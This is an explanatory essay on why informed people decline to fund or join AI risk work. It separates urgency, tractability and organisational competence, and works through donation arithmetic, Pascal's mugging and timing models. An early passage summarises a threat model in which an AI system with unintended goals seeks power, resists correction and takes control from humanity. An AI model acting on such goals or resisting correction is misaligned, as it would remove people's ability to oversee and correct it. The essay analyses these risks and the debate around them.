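# Why informed people decline to support AI risk work: urgency, tractability and the competence of organisations

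## What are the three reasons for declining to support AI risk work?

AI risk work is technical research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few thousand people do this work, and some large funders pay for it. Many others know the arguments well but still decline to give money, join or lend their names. They may refuse because they think that the danger is too distant to need work now (urgency), that extra effort would barely reduce it (tractability), or that the organisation asking for help would not deliver (actor competence).

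### The catastrophe, the work and the forms of support

Most AI risk work concerns a loss of human control. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) set out the argument in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, understand their own situation and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Developers cannot yet reliably choose which goals such systems end up with. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a system with goals that nobody intended would have reasons to gain power and resist correction. A capable enough system, or millions of copies of one, might then permanently take control from humanity. Such an outcome is usually called an existential catastrophe, which means human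 extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Fenwick and Qureshi also apply the term to a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive.

Technical researchers try to train models towards safe goals, test them for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, and build monitoring and shutdown systems that would work even if a model's goals were bad. Much of this work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Policy specialists work on auditing standards, legal liability for developers, control over access to AI chips, and treaties. Some advocates want developers to stop building larger models. The field is small for its stated aim. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people in it in 2022 and estimated a few thousand in 2025, which is roughly the staff of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

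People can support AI risk work with money or with their careers. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to pass $1 billion this year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Smaller donors can give to a pooled fund, such as the one EA Funds announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which will make grants mainly for technical safety and governance. The careers can be in research, government, cybersecurity, journalism or office management.

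Supporting AI risk work can also mean signing a statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, is one sentence long and states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a more demanding statement. Signing it means backing a law against developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute lists 134,015 signatures.

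These acts require different beliefs, so a person can consistently sign a statement without donating. The 2023 sentence names no organisation, method or date, and a person could sign it while thinking every existing AI safety group is useless. Someone who signs the call for a prohibition presumably thinks that a prohibition would help. A donor has to choose a recipient, and a person changing career risks years of work on the choice.

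### Urgency, tractability and actor competence

Urgency is the judgement of how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and so whether work is needed now. We can test whether it is someone's reason for declining by asking if they would support the work once convinced that the danger was only a few years away. For example, a retired engineer might accept that advanced AI could end humanity, think research would help and know a good institute to do it, but expect nothing dangerous before 2100. She would keep her money invested so that someone closer to the date could spend it.

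*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement (EAs), who try to find the ways of doing the most good. All of them doubted the risk of human extinction from AI or thought that the movement overrated work on it. One did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) within 50 years, and so wanted to spend less on it than on nuclear war and bioweapons. When Trötzmüller asked what would follow if AGI came in 20 years, the interviewee answered that a lot of effort would be right "even if it's not likely to succeed". This answer rules out low tractability as the interviewee's reason for giving AI a lower priority.

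Tractability is a person's judgement of how far extra effort by a capable actor would reduce the risk. The definition specifies a capable actor to exclude doubts about the quality of any real organisation. One test is whether the person would fund the work if the best team they could imagine were doing it. A civil servant might expect dangerous AI within a decade and dread it, but refuse to fund even that team because he believes that rival companies and states will build whatever gives them an edge, no treaty will hold, and no safety method will be ready in time.

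Actor competence is a judgement about how much of the achievable risk reduction a particular organisation would deliver. To test whether this is someone's reason for declining, we can ask whether they would support the same project from another organisation. For example, a programme officer at a foundation might think the danger is close and the research is promising, but the institute asking her for money missed every deadline on its last two grants, and nobody on its staff has run a project of this size. She declines, and the following month she funds a university group with nearly the same plan. Her refusal doesn't reduce the money available to the field as a whole, whereas the engineer and the civil servant would each withhold money from everyone in it.

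The same judgement comes up where no charity is involved. A voter asked to back a licensing law for AI developers has to consider whether the regulator could enforce it, and a graduate thinking of a career in AI safety has to consider their own abilities. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees complained that the movement pushes people into the field who would be better at something else.

### Why the three get confused

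The engineer, the civil servant and the programme officer could all say "it's not worth funding". Suppose a fundraiser shows each of them evidence that AI is improving faster than almost anyone predicted. The engineer may well change her mind. The civil servant already believed it, and if anything the evidence makes him less hopeful. The programme officer accepts the evidence but still asks about the missed deadlines.

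The fundraiser needs to find the person's crux, a belief that, if it changed, would change their decision. The EA Forum wiki entry *Crux* gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would move to another problem if they stopped expecting it. In *Double Crux*, a chapter from the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, Sabien observes that people who argue to win have a motive to hide their cruxes. They may list a crux among eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the other ten. Sabien recommends that each side tell the other which beliefs their position depends on.

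That assumes people know their own reasons, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, argues that often they do not. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, kept hearing that nobody should believe him because he had no PhD. He thought listeners had dismissed the idea on first hearing, as science fiction or a doomsday cult, and found a reason afterwards. If he had earned a doctorate, they would have looked for another reason. His example is Eric Drexler, whose critics demanded technical details and a PhD for his vision of nanotechnology. Drexler spent six years producing both, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds. This is an anecdote from a man explaining why people reject his own views, and the argument would be easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an awkward objection by calling it insincere. It is still useful to find out whether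 meeting an objection would change someone's answer before spending years on it.

Someone may think both that dangerous AI is a century away and that the institute asking for money is badly run. Either belief is enough reason to refuse, so changing only one would not change the decision. Neither is a crux on its own, though the two together are. An organisation could spend five years repairing its management and the donor could still refuse, even if their objection to its management had been sincere.

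Objections are also easy to misread. Another of Trötzmüller's interviewees argued that small research institutes find out little that matters about alignment because they have no direct access to the models that the big companies are building. This is an objection to the institutes, though it can look like pessimism about alignment research. The interviewee thought that progress was happening inside companies such as OpenAI and Google, and wanted the money to go towards influencing those companies and their regulators. A fundraiser for a small institute who replied that the problem can be solved would be making a point the interviewee already accepted.

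A funder can also reject a proposal without doubting the cause. Coefficient Giving cites the possible arrival of transformative AI within the next few years as a reason to move faster, and its belief in particular teams as a reason to fund them generously. Yet it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can put its most important bets first.

### Grounds that lie outside the three

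Some refusals have nothing to do with any of this, and to force them into the scheme would misdescribe the people who make them.

Severity is the judgement of how bad the outcome would be, and how likely it is, once powerful AI exists. A person can expect such AI next year and still think it no threat. Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted the threat, arguing that people will always check what an AI system proposes before anyone carries it out, or that a machine without a body can do only limited damage. Severity is easy to confuse with urgency because forecasts often combine them. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and Fenwick and Qureshi report that the answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A low answer could mean that the reviewer expected AI to be harmless or expected it to arrive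 late. The belief that developers will solve alignment anyway, because unsafe products do not sell, concerns both severity and tractability, since it implies that catastrophe is unlikely and that extra effort would achieve little.

Some people decline because they think other causes do more good. One interviewee looked at prizes of thousands of dollars for imagining future AI worlds and thought of the children's lives that the money could save. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but they want the debate to move away from AGI and towards holding people accountable for AI. Almost any refusal can be expressed as a preference for another cause. The wiki page *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes opportunity cost, the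 argument that AI safety matters but something else matters more. Among the possible reasons it gives are that AI is a long way off, which is an argument about urgency, and that safety research achieves little until advanced systems exist to test it on, which is an argument about tractability. Opportunity cost is a separate reason only when a person would grant that the danger is near, that the work helps and that the organisation is good, and would still send the money elsewhere.

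Some people also decline because of their values. Much of the case for putting extinction above other disasters rests on the people who would never be born, and someone who gives little weight to future people will find that part weak. How much this matters depends on the odds of extinction. Eight billion living people would die, so at a 10% chance within their lifetimes the case hardly needs to count future people, while at one in a million it may depend entirely on them. A few people would not regard replacement by AI systems as a loss at all, since they see such systems as worthy successors. Others object to basing decisions on tiny chances of enormous stakes. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. Someone who rejects such reasoning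 can accept every estimate put to them and still decline to support the work.

Trötzmüller also found that some interviewees distrusted the field. One thought it resembled a cult around Yudkowsky, and another was suspicious of AI researchers who ask charities to fund AI research. This distrust can affect how people judge urgency, tractability and competence, since most outsiders learn about timelines, methods and organisations from people in the field.

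Urgency, tractability and actor competence are analytical categories, and people rarely state their reasons in these terms. A few texts come close, including an early one by Karnofsky (2012), who assessed an AI risk organisation's arguments, its competence and the wider cause under separate headings. In conversation, people are more likely to mix their reasons together. Trötzmüller planned to report how many interviewees thought extinction from AI was plausible and how many thought the work was overrated, but had to give up the count because most people who discussed the second question in detail kept returning to the first.

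## How do the three judgements combine in a decision to give?

Most people who decline to support AI risk work have some view of its urgency, its tractability and the competence of the organisations doing it. Each view is a matter of degree, but a donor has to turn all three into a yes-or-no decision about one organisation. Effective altruists have a framework for combining such estimates when they compare causes, though it has no term for the organisation that would receive the money.

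### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A donor wants to know how much good one extra dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the estimate into three factors. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the units for each factor.

| Factor | Question | Unit |
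|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would more resources solve? | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How large an increase is one more dollar? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When we multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, the world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of it. Importance is then 10,000 lives for each 1% solved. Tractability is 0.01% of the problem solved for each 1% increase in spending, and a 1% increase costs $1 million. The product is 100 lives per $1 million, or $10,000 a life.

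Neglectedness belongs in the product because the next dollar usually achieves less in a crowded field. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect a particular rate of decline. Suppose a field has many separate problems, their costs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, and the hard problems are on average worth no more than the easy ones. About as many problems will then cost between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 million and $10 million. Solving the more expensive group takes ten times the money and does about the same amount of good. The total good done therefore grows as k log R, where R is the resources spent, and one more dollar adds k/R. Tractability corresponds to k and neglectedness to 1/R.

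Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025. If the whole field had grown at that pace, the logarithmic rule implies that the next dollar would now buy about half as much as before. The rule is approximate, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail near the beginning and end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest. In one of his models, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When their resources rise from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. AI risk work could depart from the rule by much more, since a treaty on AI development, for example, might achieve almost nothing until the last major power signs it.

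The example of the million lives also shows a weakness in the framework. We could have skipped the three factors and noted that $100 million saves 10,000 lives. To fill in all three, a donor must either already know the cost-effectiveness or guess at least one factor, usually tractability. Splitting the estimate helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Evaluation Frameworks* (Dickens, 2016) accepts the framework as a way to get a rough overview of a cause, but recommends dropping it once a donor knows enough to estimate the effect of a particular gift.

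### Where urgency and competence fit

None of the three factors is specifically about timing. 80,000 Hours scores importance partly by how much solving a problem would reduce the risk of extinction, so a person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely this century will tend to give AI a low score for importance. That score combines urgency and severity, as do the forecasts of catastrophe by 2070.

This fits the retired engineer poorly, since she would leave the work to people living closer to 2100. She thinks extinction in 2110 would be as bad as extinction in 2030, so she does not dispute the problem's importance. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to allow for problems that will attract much more effort in future.

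The framework's formula has no term for competence, so a programme officer worried about missed deadlines cannot include that concern in the score. Dickens complains that the framework "assesses problems, not solutions", whereas donors pay for something specific, such as deworming treatments or lobbying for a bill. Someone at 80,000 Hours replied under the post that donors ultimately give to people and organisations, which can change their plans, and recommended looking at the quality of the team when funding new areas or start-ups. The nearest thing to a measure of competence is a separate score for personal fit, which is meant for people choosing a career and can raise their estimated impact up to a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours considers it less relevant to people who give money.

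### A calculation for one organisation

For a gift to a particular organisation, we can multiply the three judgements themselves:

expected cut in the probability of catastrophe per $1 million = u × t × c

Urgency, u, is the probability that dangerous AI arrives while today's work still matters. Tractability, t, is how much $1 million spent by a fully competent actor would cut the probability of catastrophe, given that such AI arrives. Competence, c, is the share of that cut that this organisation would deliver. The older framework's tractability and neglectedness both go into t, since a dollar achieves less in a crowded field.

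An imaginary supporter and an imaginary decliner agree on severity. The supporter puts u at 0.8, t at 0.00001 and c at 0.5, which multiply to 4 in a million. The decliner puts them at 0.1, 0.000001 and 0.2, which multiply to 2 in 100 million. Both will give only if the product is above 1 in 10 million, because otherwise they think their money would do at least as much good elsewhere. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and we count only them, that threshold is 800 lives saved per $1 million, or $1,250 a life. The organisation saves a life for about $31 by the supporter's estimates and for $6,250 by the decliner's.

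To find out which disagreement matters, we can give one person the other's estimate of a single factor and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the results in units of 1 in 10 million, so a person gives when the number is above 1.

| Estimates | Decliner | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| All three their own | 0.2 | 40 |
| The other person's urgency | 1.6 | 5 |
| The other person's tractability | 2 | 4 |
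| The other person's competence | 0.5 | 16 |

The decliner would give after adopting the supporter's view of either urgency or tractability, so each is a crux. Adopting the supporter's view of the organisation would not be enough, because even a perfect organisation (c = 1) would only raise the decliner's estimate to the bar, not above it.

None of the three swaps would stop the supporter from giving. Even if the supporter accepted that dangerous AI probably won't arrive in time for today's work to matter, they would still give because their estimate of tractability is so high. Only the decliner's urgency and tractability together would bring the supporter below the bar, at 0.5. So a crux for one side need not be one for the other. Arguing about timelines might change the decliner's decision, but the supporter could lose that argument and still give.

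The supporter's product is 200 times the decliner's because their estimates differ by a factor of 8 for urgency, 10 for tractability and 2.5 for competence. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add instead of multiplying, urgency accounts for about 39% of the gap, tractability for 43% and competence for 17%. Competence is therefore part of the disagreement, though changing it alone alters neither decision.

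Which beliefs are cruxes also depends on the bar. At 0.4 in 10 million, the decliner would give after adopting only the supporter's judgement of competence, but at 3 in 10 million, adopting any one of the supporter's judgements would not be enough. Two people with identical beliefs about AI can therefore have different cruxes because one of them knows of a better use for the money.

Neither u nor c can be more than 1, so good news about an organisation can raise the decliner's product fivefold at most, while the estimate of t could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But c can be negative, because some donors think that certain safety organisations make things worse, for example by helping AI companies build more capable models. For these donors, evidence that AI is arriving sooner or that organisations can easily affect the outcome strengthens the case against giving to those groups.

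The numbers are less precise than the arithmetic makes them look. 80,000 Hours scores its factors so that two points mean a tenfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call. It is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. The supporter and the decliner are 4.6 points apart on that scale.

### When one judgement changes another

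Swapping one factor at a time assumes that the others stay the same, and often they don't. Suppose the decliner becomes convinced that dangerous AI is three years away. Urgency rises to 0.8, and the product to 1.6 in 10 million, which is above the bar. But three years is a short time to solve a hard research problem. If the decliner therefore cuts the estimate of tractability by 40%, the product falls to 0.96 in 10 million, which is below the bar, and the decliner still doesn't give. The estimate of the organisation's competence may also need revising if the organisation takes two years to hire and train its staff.

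Shorter timelines can also reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose a donor is certain that dangerous AI is coming and thinks it equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 15. One project is a theory of safe AI design that needs a decade of work. Each $1 million spent on it would cut the risk by 10 in a million if AI comes late, and by nothing if it comes early. The other project tests existing models. The same amount spent on testing would cut the risk by 4 in a million if AI comes early and by 1 in a million if it comes late. On average, the theory is worth 5 in a million and the testing 2.5. If the donor then raises the chance of early arrival to 90%, the theory's value falls to 1 in a million and the testing's rises to 3.7.

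Open Philanthropy reasoned this way in 2016, when it judged that the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would be of little use if deep learning led to transformative AI soon. The safer method is to estimate t and c separately for each period in which dangerous AI might arrive, multiply them by the probability that it arrives then, and add up the results.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept two common reasons for concentrating on the earliest date: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and an AI takeover is more likely. But they argue that by a later date people would understand the problem better and the effective altruism movement would have more resources. The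 movement has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six.

Researchers and policy specialists who can start at once probably have the most influence over takeover risk if AI comes early. Funders probably have more if it comes around 2035, because spending money takes capable people, and a new organisation can't usefully absorb billions of dollars in a year. If the date is 2027, outreach to school and university students is worth much less, and detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are worth the most. A donor and a researcher could therefore agree completely about timelines and still disagree about whether a short one is a reason to act.

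Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives goes well, which the product u × t × c leaves out. MacAskill and Taylor separately estimated that the future after an averted takeover would be worth more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, by 29% in one estimate and 54% in the other. On these figures, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should concentrate on the 2027 world only if they could cut it there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The estimates are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached a different ordering on another day.

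An argument that raises the estimate of severity can also lower the estimate of tractability. A common argument for the danger is that a superintelligent system would find a way around any safeguard. If so, research on safeguards is futile. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI is dangerous and a 50% chance that safety research would work. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the research would avert a real danger, but if the research works only on systems that were never dangerous, the chance is zero. The case for funding the research requires a serious danger that the research could make manageable.

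### Can enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities?

Some arguments for AI risk work would make all three judgements nearly irrelevant. Masrani's *Against longtermism* quotes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people are still to be born. A gift of $10,000 would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. Each $1 million would cut the probability by only 1 in 100 million, which is half the decliner's product, so the gift looks this good because of the number of future people.

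With a quadrillion lives at stake, the decliner would have to support almost any organisation. Suppose one achieved only a millionth of what a competent organisation would. By the decliner's own estimates of urgency and tractability, giving it $1 million would still save 100 lives in expectation.

Critics who speak of Pascal's mugging mean reasoning like this. In the original version, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in full. The threat is almost certainly false. But a short formula can describe an enormous number, so the stranger can always raise the stakes faster than the listener's belief in the threat shrinks. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

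Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with modest finite numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal magical rewards in return for his wallet. Pascal values its contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic.

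Defenders of AI risk work often reply that the danger is not improbable. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blogger reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within a decade and getting answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this reply misses the objection, which is about the probability that a particular action prevents the catastrophe. Even if a comet had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, that would be no reason to pay a street magician to deflect it. In the same way, a high estimate of urgency and severity can't justify a gift if t × c is tiny. Thornley still rejects the objection to AI safety, arguing that one person's chance of making a difference is not that small.

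*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another EA Forum post, proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold for when a probability is too small to act on, since people routinely and sensibly guard against risks above it. For example, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the preparation would very probably land safely anyway, but passengers don't think careful pilots are being irrational. By this standard, a $1 million gift from the supporter is an ordinary precaution, because its probability of 4 in a million is above the threshold.

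A gift of $1,000 would have a thousandth of the effect, or 4 in a billion, which is far below the line, but a thousand such gifts add up to the $1 million. The post raises the same difficulty about crossing a road without looking, which carries a risk of injury of perhaps 8 in a million each time and a much larger one over a lifetime. Its author therefore relaxes the test, so that the probability need only reach one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk. Even the decliner's estimates might pass, since they imply that $1 billion would cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000 if returns stayed constant. The decliner can argue that the money would do more good elsewhere without calling the request a mugging.

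A commenter under the post suggests that the quality of the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. If astronomers established from long observation that a tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would be reasonable to accept that figure. The mugger's probability is made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so a sceptic should shrink such estimates heavily, and more heavily the larger the claimed benefit. The post's author agrees that weak evidence calls for a discount, but wants people to quantify the discount and act on the result.

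In the supporter's case the discount would fall mainly on t, since there is no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. The supporter's product is 40 times the bar, so they would still give after a tenfold discount but not after a hundredfold one. A larger estimate of the stakes would not settle the decision in favour of AI risk work either, because a quadrillion future lives would count equally in favour of preventing an engineered pandemic that could end humanity. The bar would rise with the stakes, and the donor would still have to compare how likely each gift is to work.

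## Do people decline because they think the danger is far off?

The imaginary decliner gave dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving while today's work still matters. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, would presumably have put that chance near zero. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots* (also carried by Robohub, 2015), he compared work on stopping evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, which might become a serious problem once people have settled there but which nobody can usefully work on today. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more about jobs, since smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation displaced farm labourers.

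Ng's doubts about tractability follow from his doubts about urgency. He thought the problem was too distant for him to see where to begin, but he didn't call it insoluble. Someone who reasons this way might drop both objections once a dangerous system looked close, so it makes sense to argue with them first about when such a system might arrive.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for working on AI risk later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he agreed that AI will one day be a large part of the world and will then deserve a fair amount of effort. But he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

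One of Hanson's reasons for leaving the work until later is that later workers will know more. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be built, what place it would have in the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Hanson thinks people usually anticipate problems well only when they have a concrete design in front of them. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could have founded a field of nuclear safety, but doing so 900 years before anyone needed it would have been absurd.

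Waiting also leaves more money to spend, a point Hanson made again in 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on his blog Overcoming Bias. If the retired engineer invests $1,000 at 3% a year above inflation, whoever spends it in 2095 will have about $7,700 in today's money and will know far better how to use it.

Hanson also worries that if many people warn about AI long before it is an acute problem, the public may learn to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering and ignore them when they are right. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has spent years trying to reduce existential risk, shares some of this concern. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he warns that if transformative AI takes until 2035, people who work on catastrophic risk may have lost much of their influence, because so many years will have passed without the effects they talked about.

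Hanson does say that waiting would be a mistake if AI arrived in a single leap. In the scenario Yudkowsky called "foom", computers improve slowly until one system suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. People could act only before the jump, and they wouldn't know when it was coming. If the average wait is two centuries and every year is equally likely, the chance of the jump coming next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson considers high enough to do something about. If AI instead results from thousands of small advances, the wait might be 10% shorter or longer than two centuries, so next year is hardly a concern.

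Hanson therefore asks how "lumpy" past innovation has been. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since 1800 also rose fairly smoothly. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

By 2022 Hanson was also arguing that a gradual transition would be manageable. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would notice quickly and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against coups by their own managers and officers, and liability insurance could cover much of the damage to bystanders. This is a claim about severity, so his refusal doesn't depend only on when AGI arrives. Someone who persuaded him that AGI was coming in 2030 would still have to persuade him that it would come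 with too little warning, or that the usual remedies would fail.

### Warning may be short and preparation slow

Waiting for clearer evidence works only if the evidence arrives in time to use it. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates probably won't be resolved until transformative AI is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. He also warns ministers against believing whichever credible date suits them, which would be like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't erupt.

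Fields and institutions also take years to build. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to consult them. Hanson could rightly reply that people should found a field shortly before they need it, but the argument then depends on the forecast. If a field takes ten years to build and the date of arrival is uncertain, the founders need to start ten years before the earliest date they take seriously.

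Hanson's argument about saving is better advice for funders than for researchers, who can't save this year's work for later the way a donor can invest this year's money. Even a donor may do less good by waiting. If clear signs of danger bring in large sums from governments and companies, each dollar of the engineer's $7,700 will achieve less.

Hanson had also written that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a forum post drafted in 2017, replied with reasons for urgency that apply even without a sudden jump. AI systems might push people aside over several years, with each step profitable for the company taking it, and those years might still be too few to solve alignment from scratch. A defender of waiting would answer that progress on a problem depends mostly on the total effort devoted to it, so a large late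 push could succeed. Whether that is right depends on how far researchers can work in parallel.

### Models of when work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord starts with an effect that favours waiting, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on AI safety may later learn that another risk was greater, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, a year of work is therefore worth more if it is done later.

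Four effects favour starting early:

- **Course setting.** If people are preparing for the wrong risk, a correction is worth more the sooner they make it.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree or a better-run organisation pays off over all the years that follow.
- **Growth.** Ord thinks that an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that nobody can do at the same time, just as builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first.

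Ord was least sure about serial depth, the argument that some work must start early because its steps have to be done in order. He was unsure because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of two years at most, which gives some support to concentrating effort late. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He would therefore have agreed with much of the case for waiting but still asked for money, more for recruitment and strategy than for technical research.

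Those guesses assumed a long wait. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He did not include the possibility that AI might come much sooner. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) contains two models that allow for it.

Cotton-Barratt compares a "soon" problem, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" problem, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on either is

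v = p × m

where p is the probability that we face that problem and m is the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so Cotton-Barratt applies the logarithmic rule to the chance of success. One more unit of work then adds n/r, where r is all the work that people do before the deadline and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Dividing the soon problem's value by the later one's gives

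v(soon) ÷ v(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(soon)]

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of these ratios, and of one more that the second model needs.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing the problem, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
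| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the near-term problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the near-term problem is less than a quarter as likely. Many people will have time to work on AI that arrives in 2070, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in a few years.

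The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If a donor raises the total work on a problem by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher for good. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls. The comparison then depends on how much a 1% increase costs, which is less for the problem that has received less work so far. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the sooner one.

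Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The models' inputs are a few guesses from one institute. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. Still, with the other ratios at their medians, it suggests that work on the risk from early AI is worth less than work on the later risk only when the early risk is less than a fifteenth as likely. Ng and Hanson may have thought the odds were that low, but thinking that AI will *probably* take decades is not by itself a good reason to wait.

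People also have a social reason to put the work off. Even if a 1% estimate for early AI were reasonable, the preparation would look silly afterwards in 99 cases out of 100. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this keeps people away from work on early scenarios, since few want to spend 20 years on something that will very likely look like a waste of time.

Funders can spend some of their money now and save the rest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on gaining influence, to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Even while saving, the funder can start the projects that take longest.

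### Where timelines stand in December 2026

Few forecasters now give dates as distant as Ng's or Hanson's. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30. Today, many who defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives relatively distant dates for AGI. It reports a survey, taken between 20 April and 11 May, of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with measured records of accurate forecasts. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks,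 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

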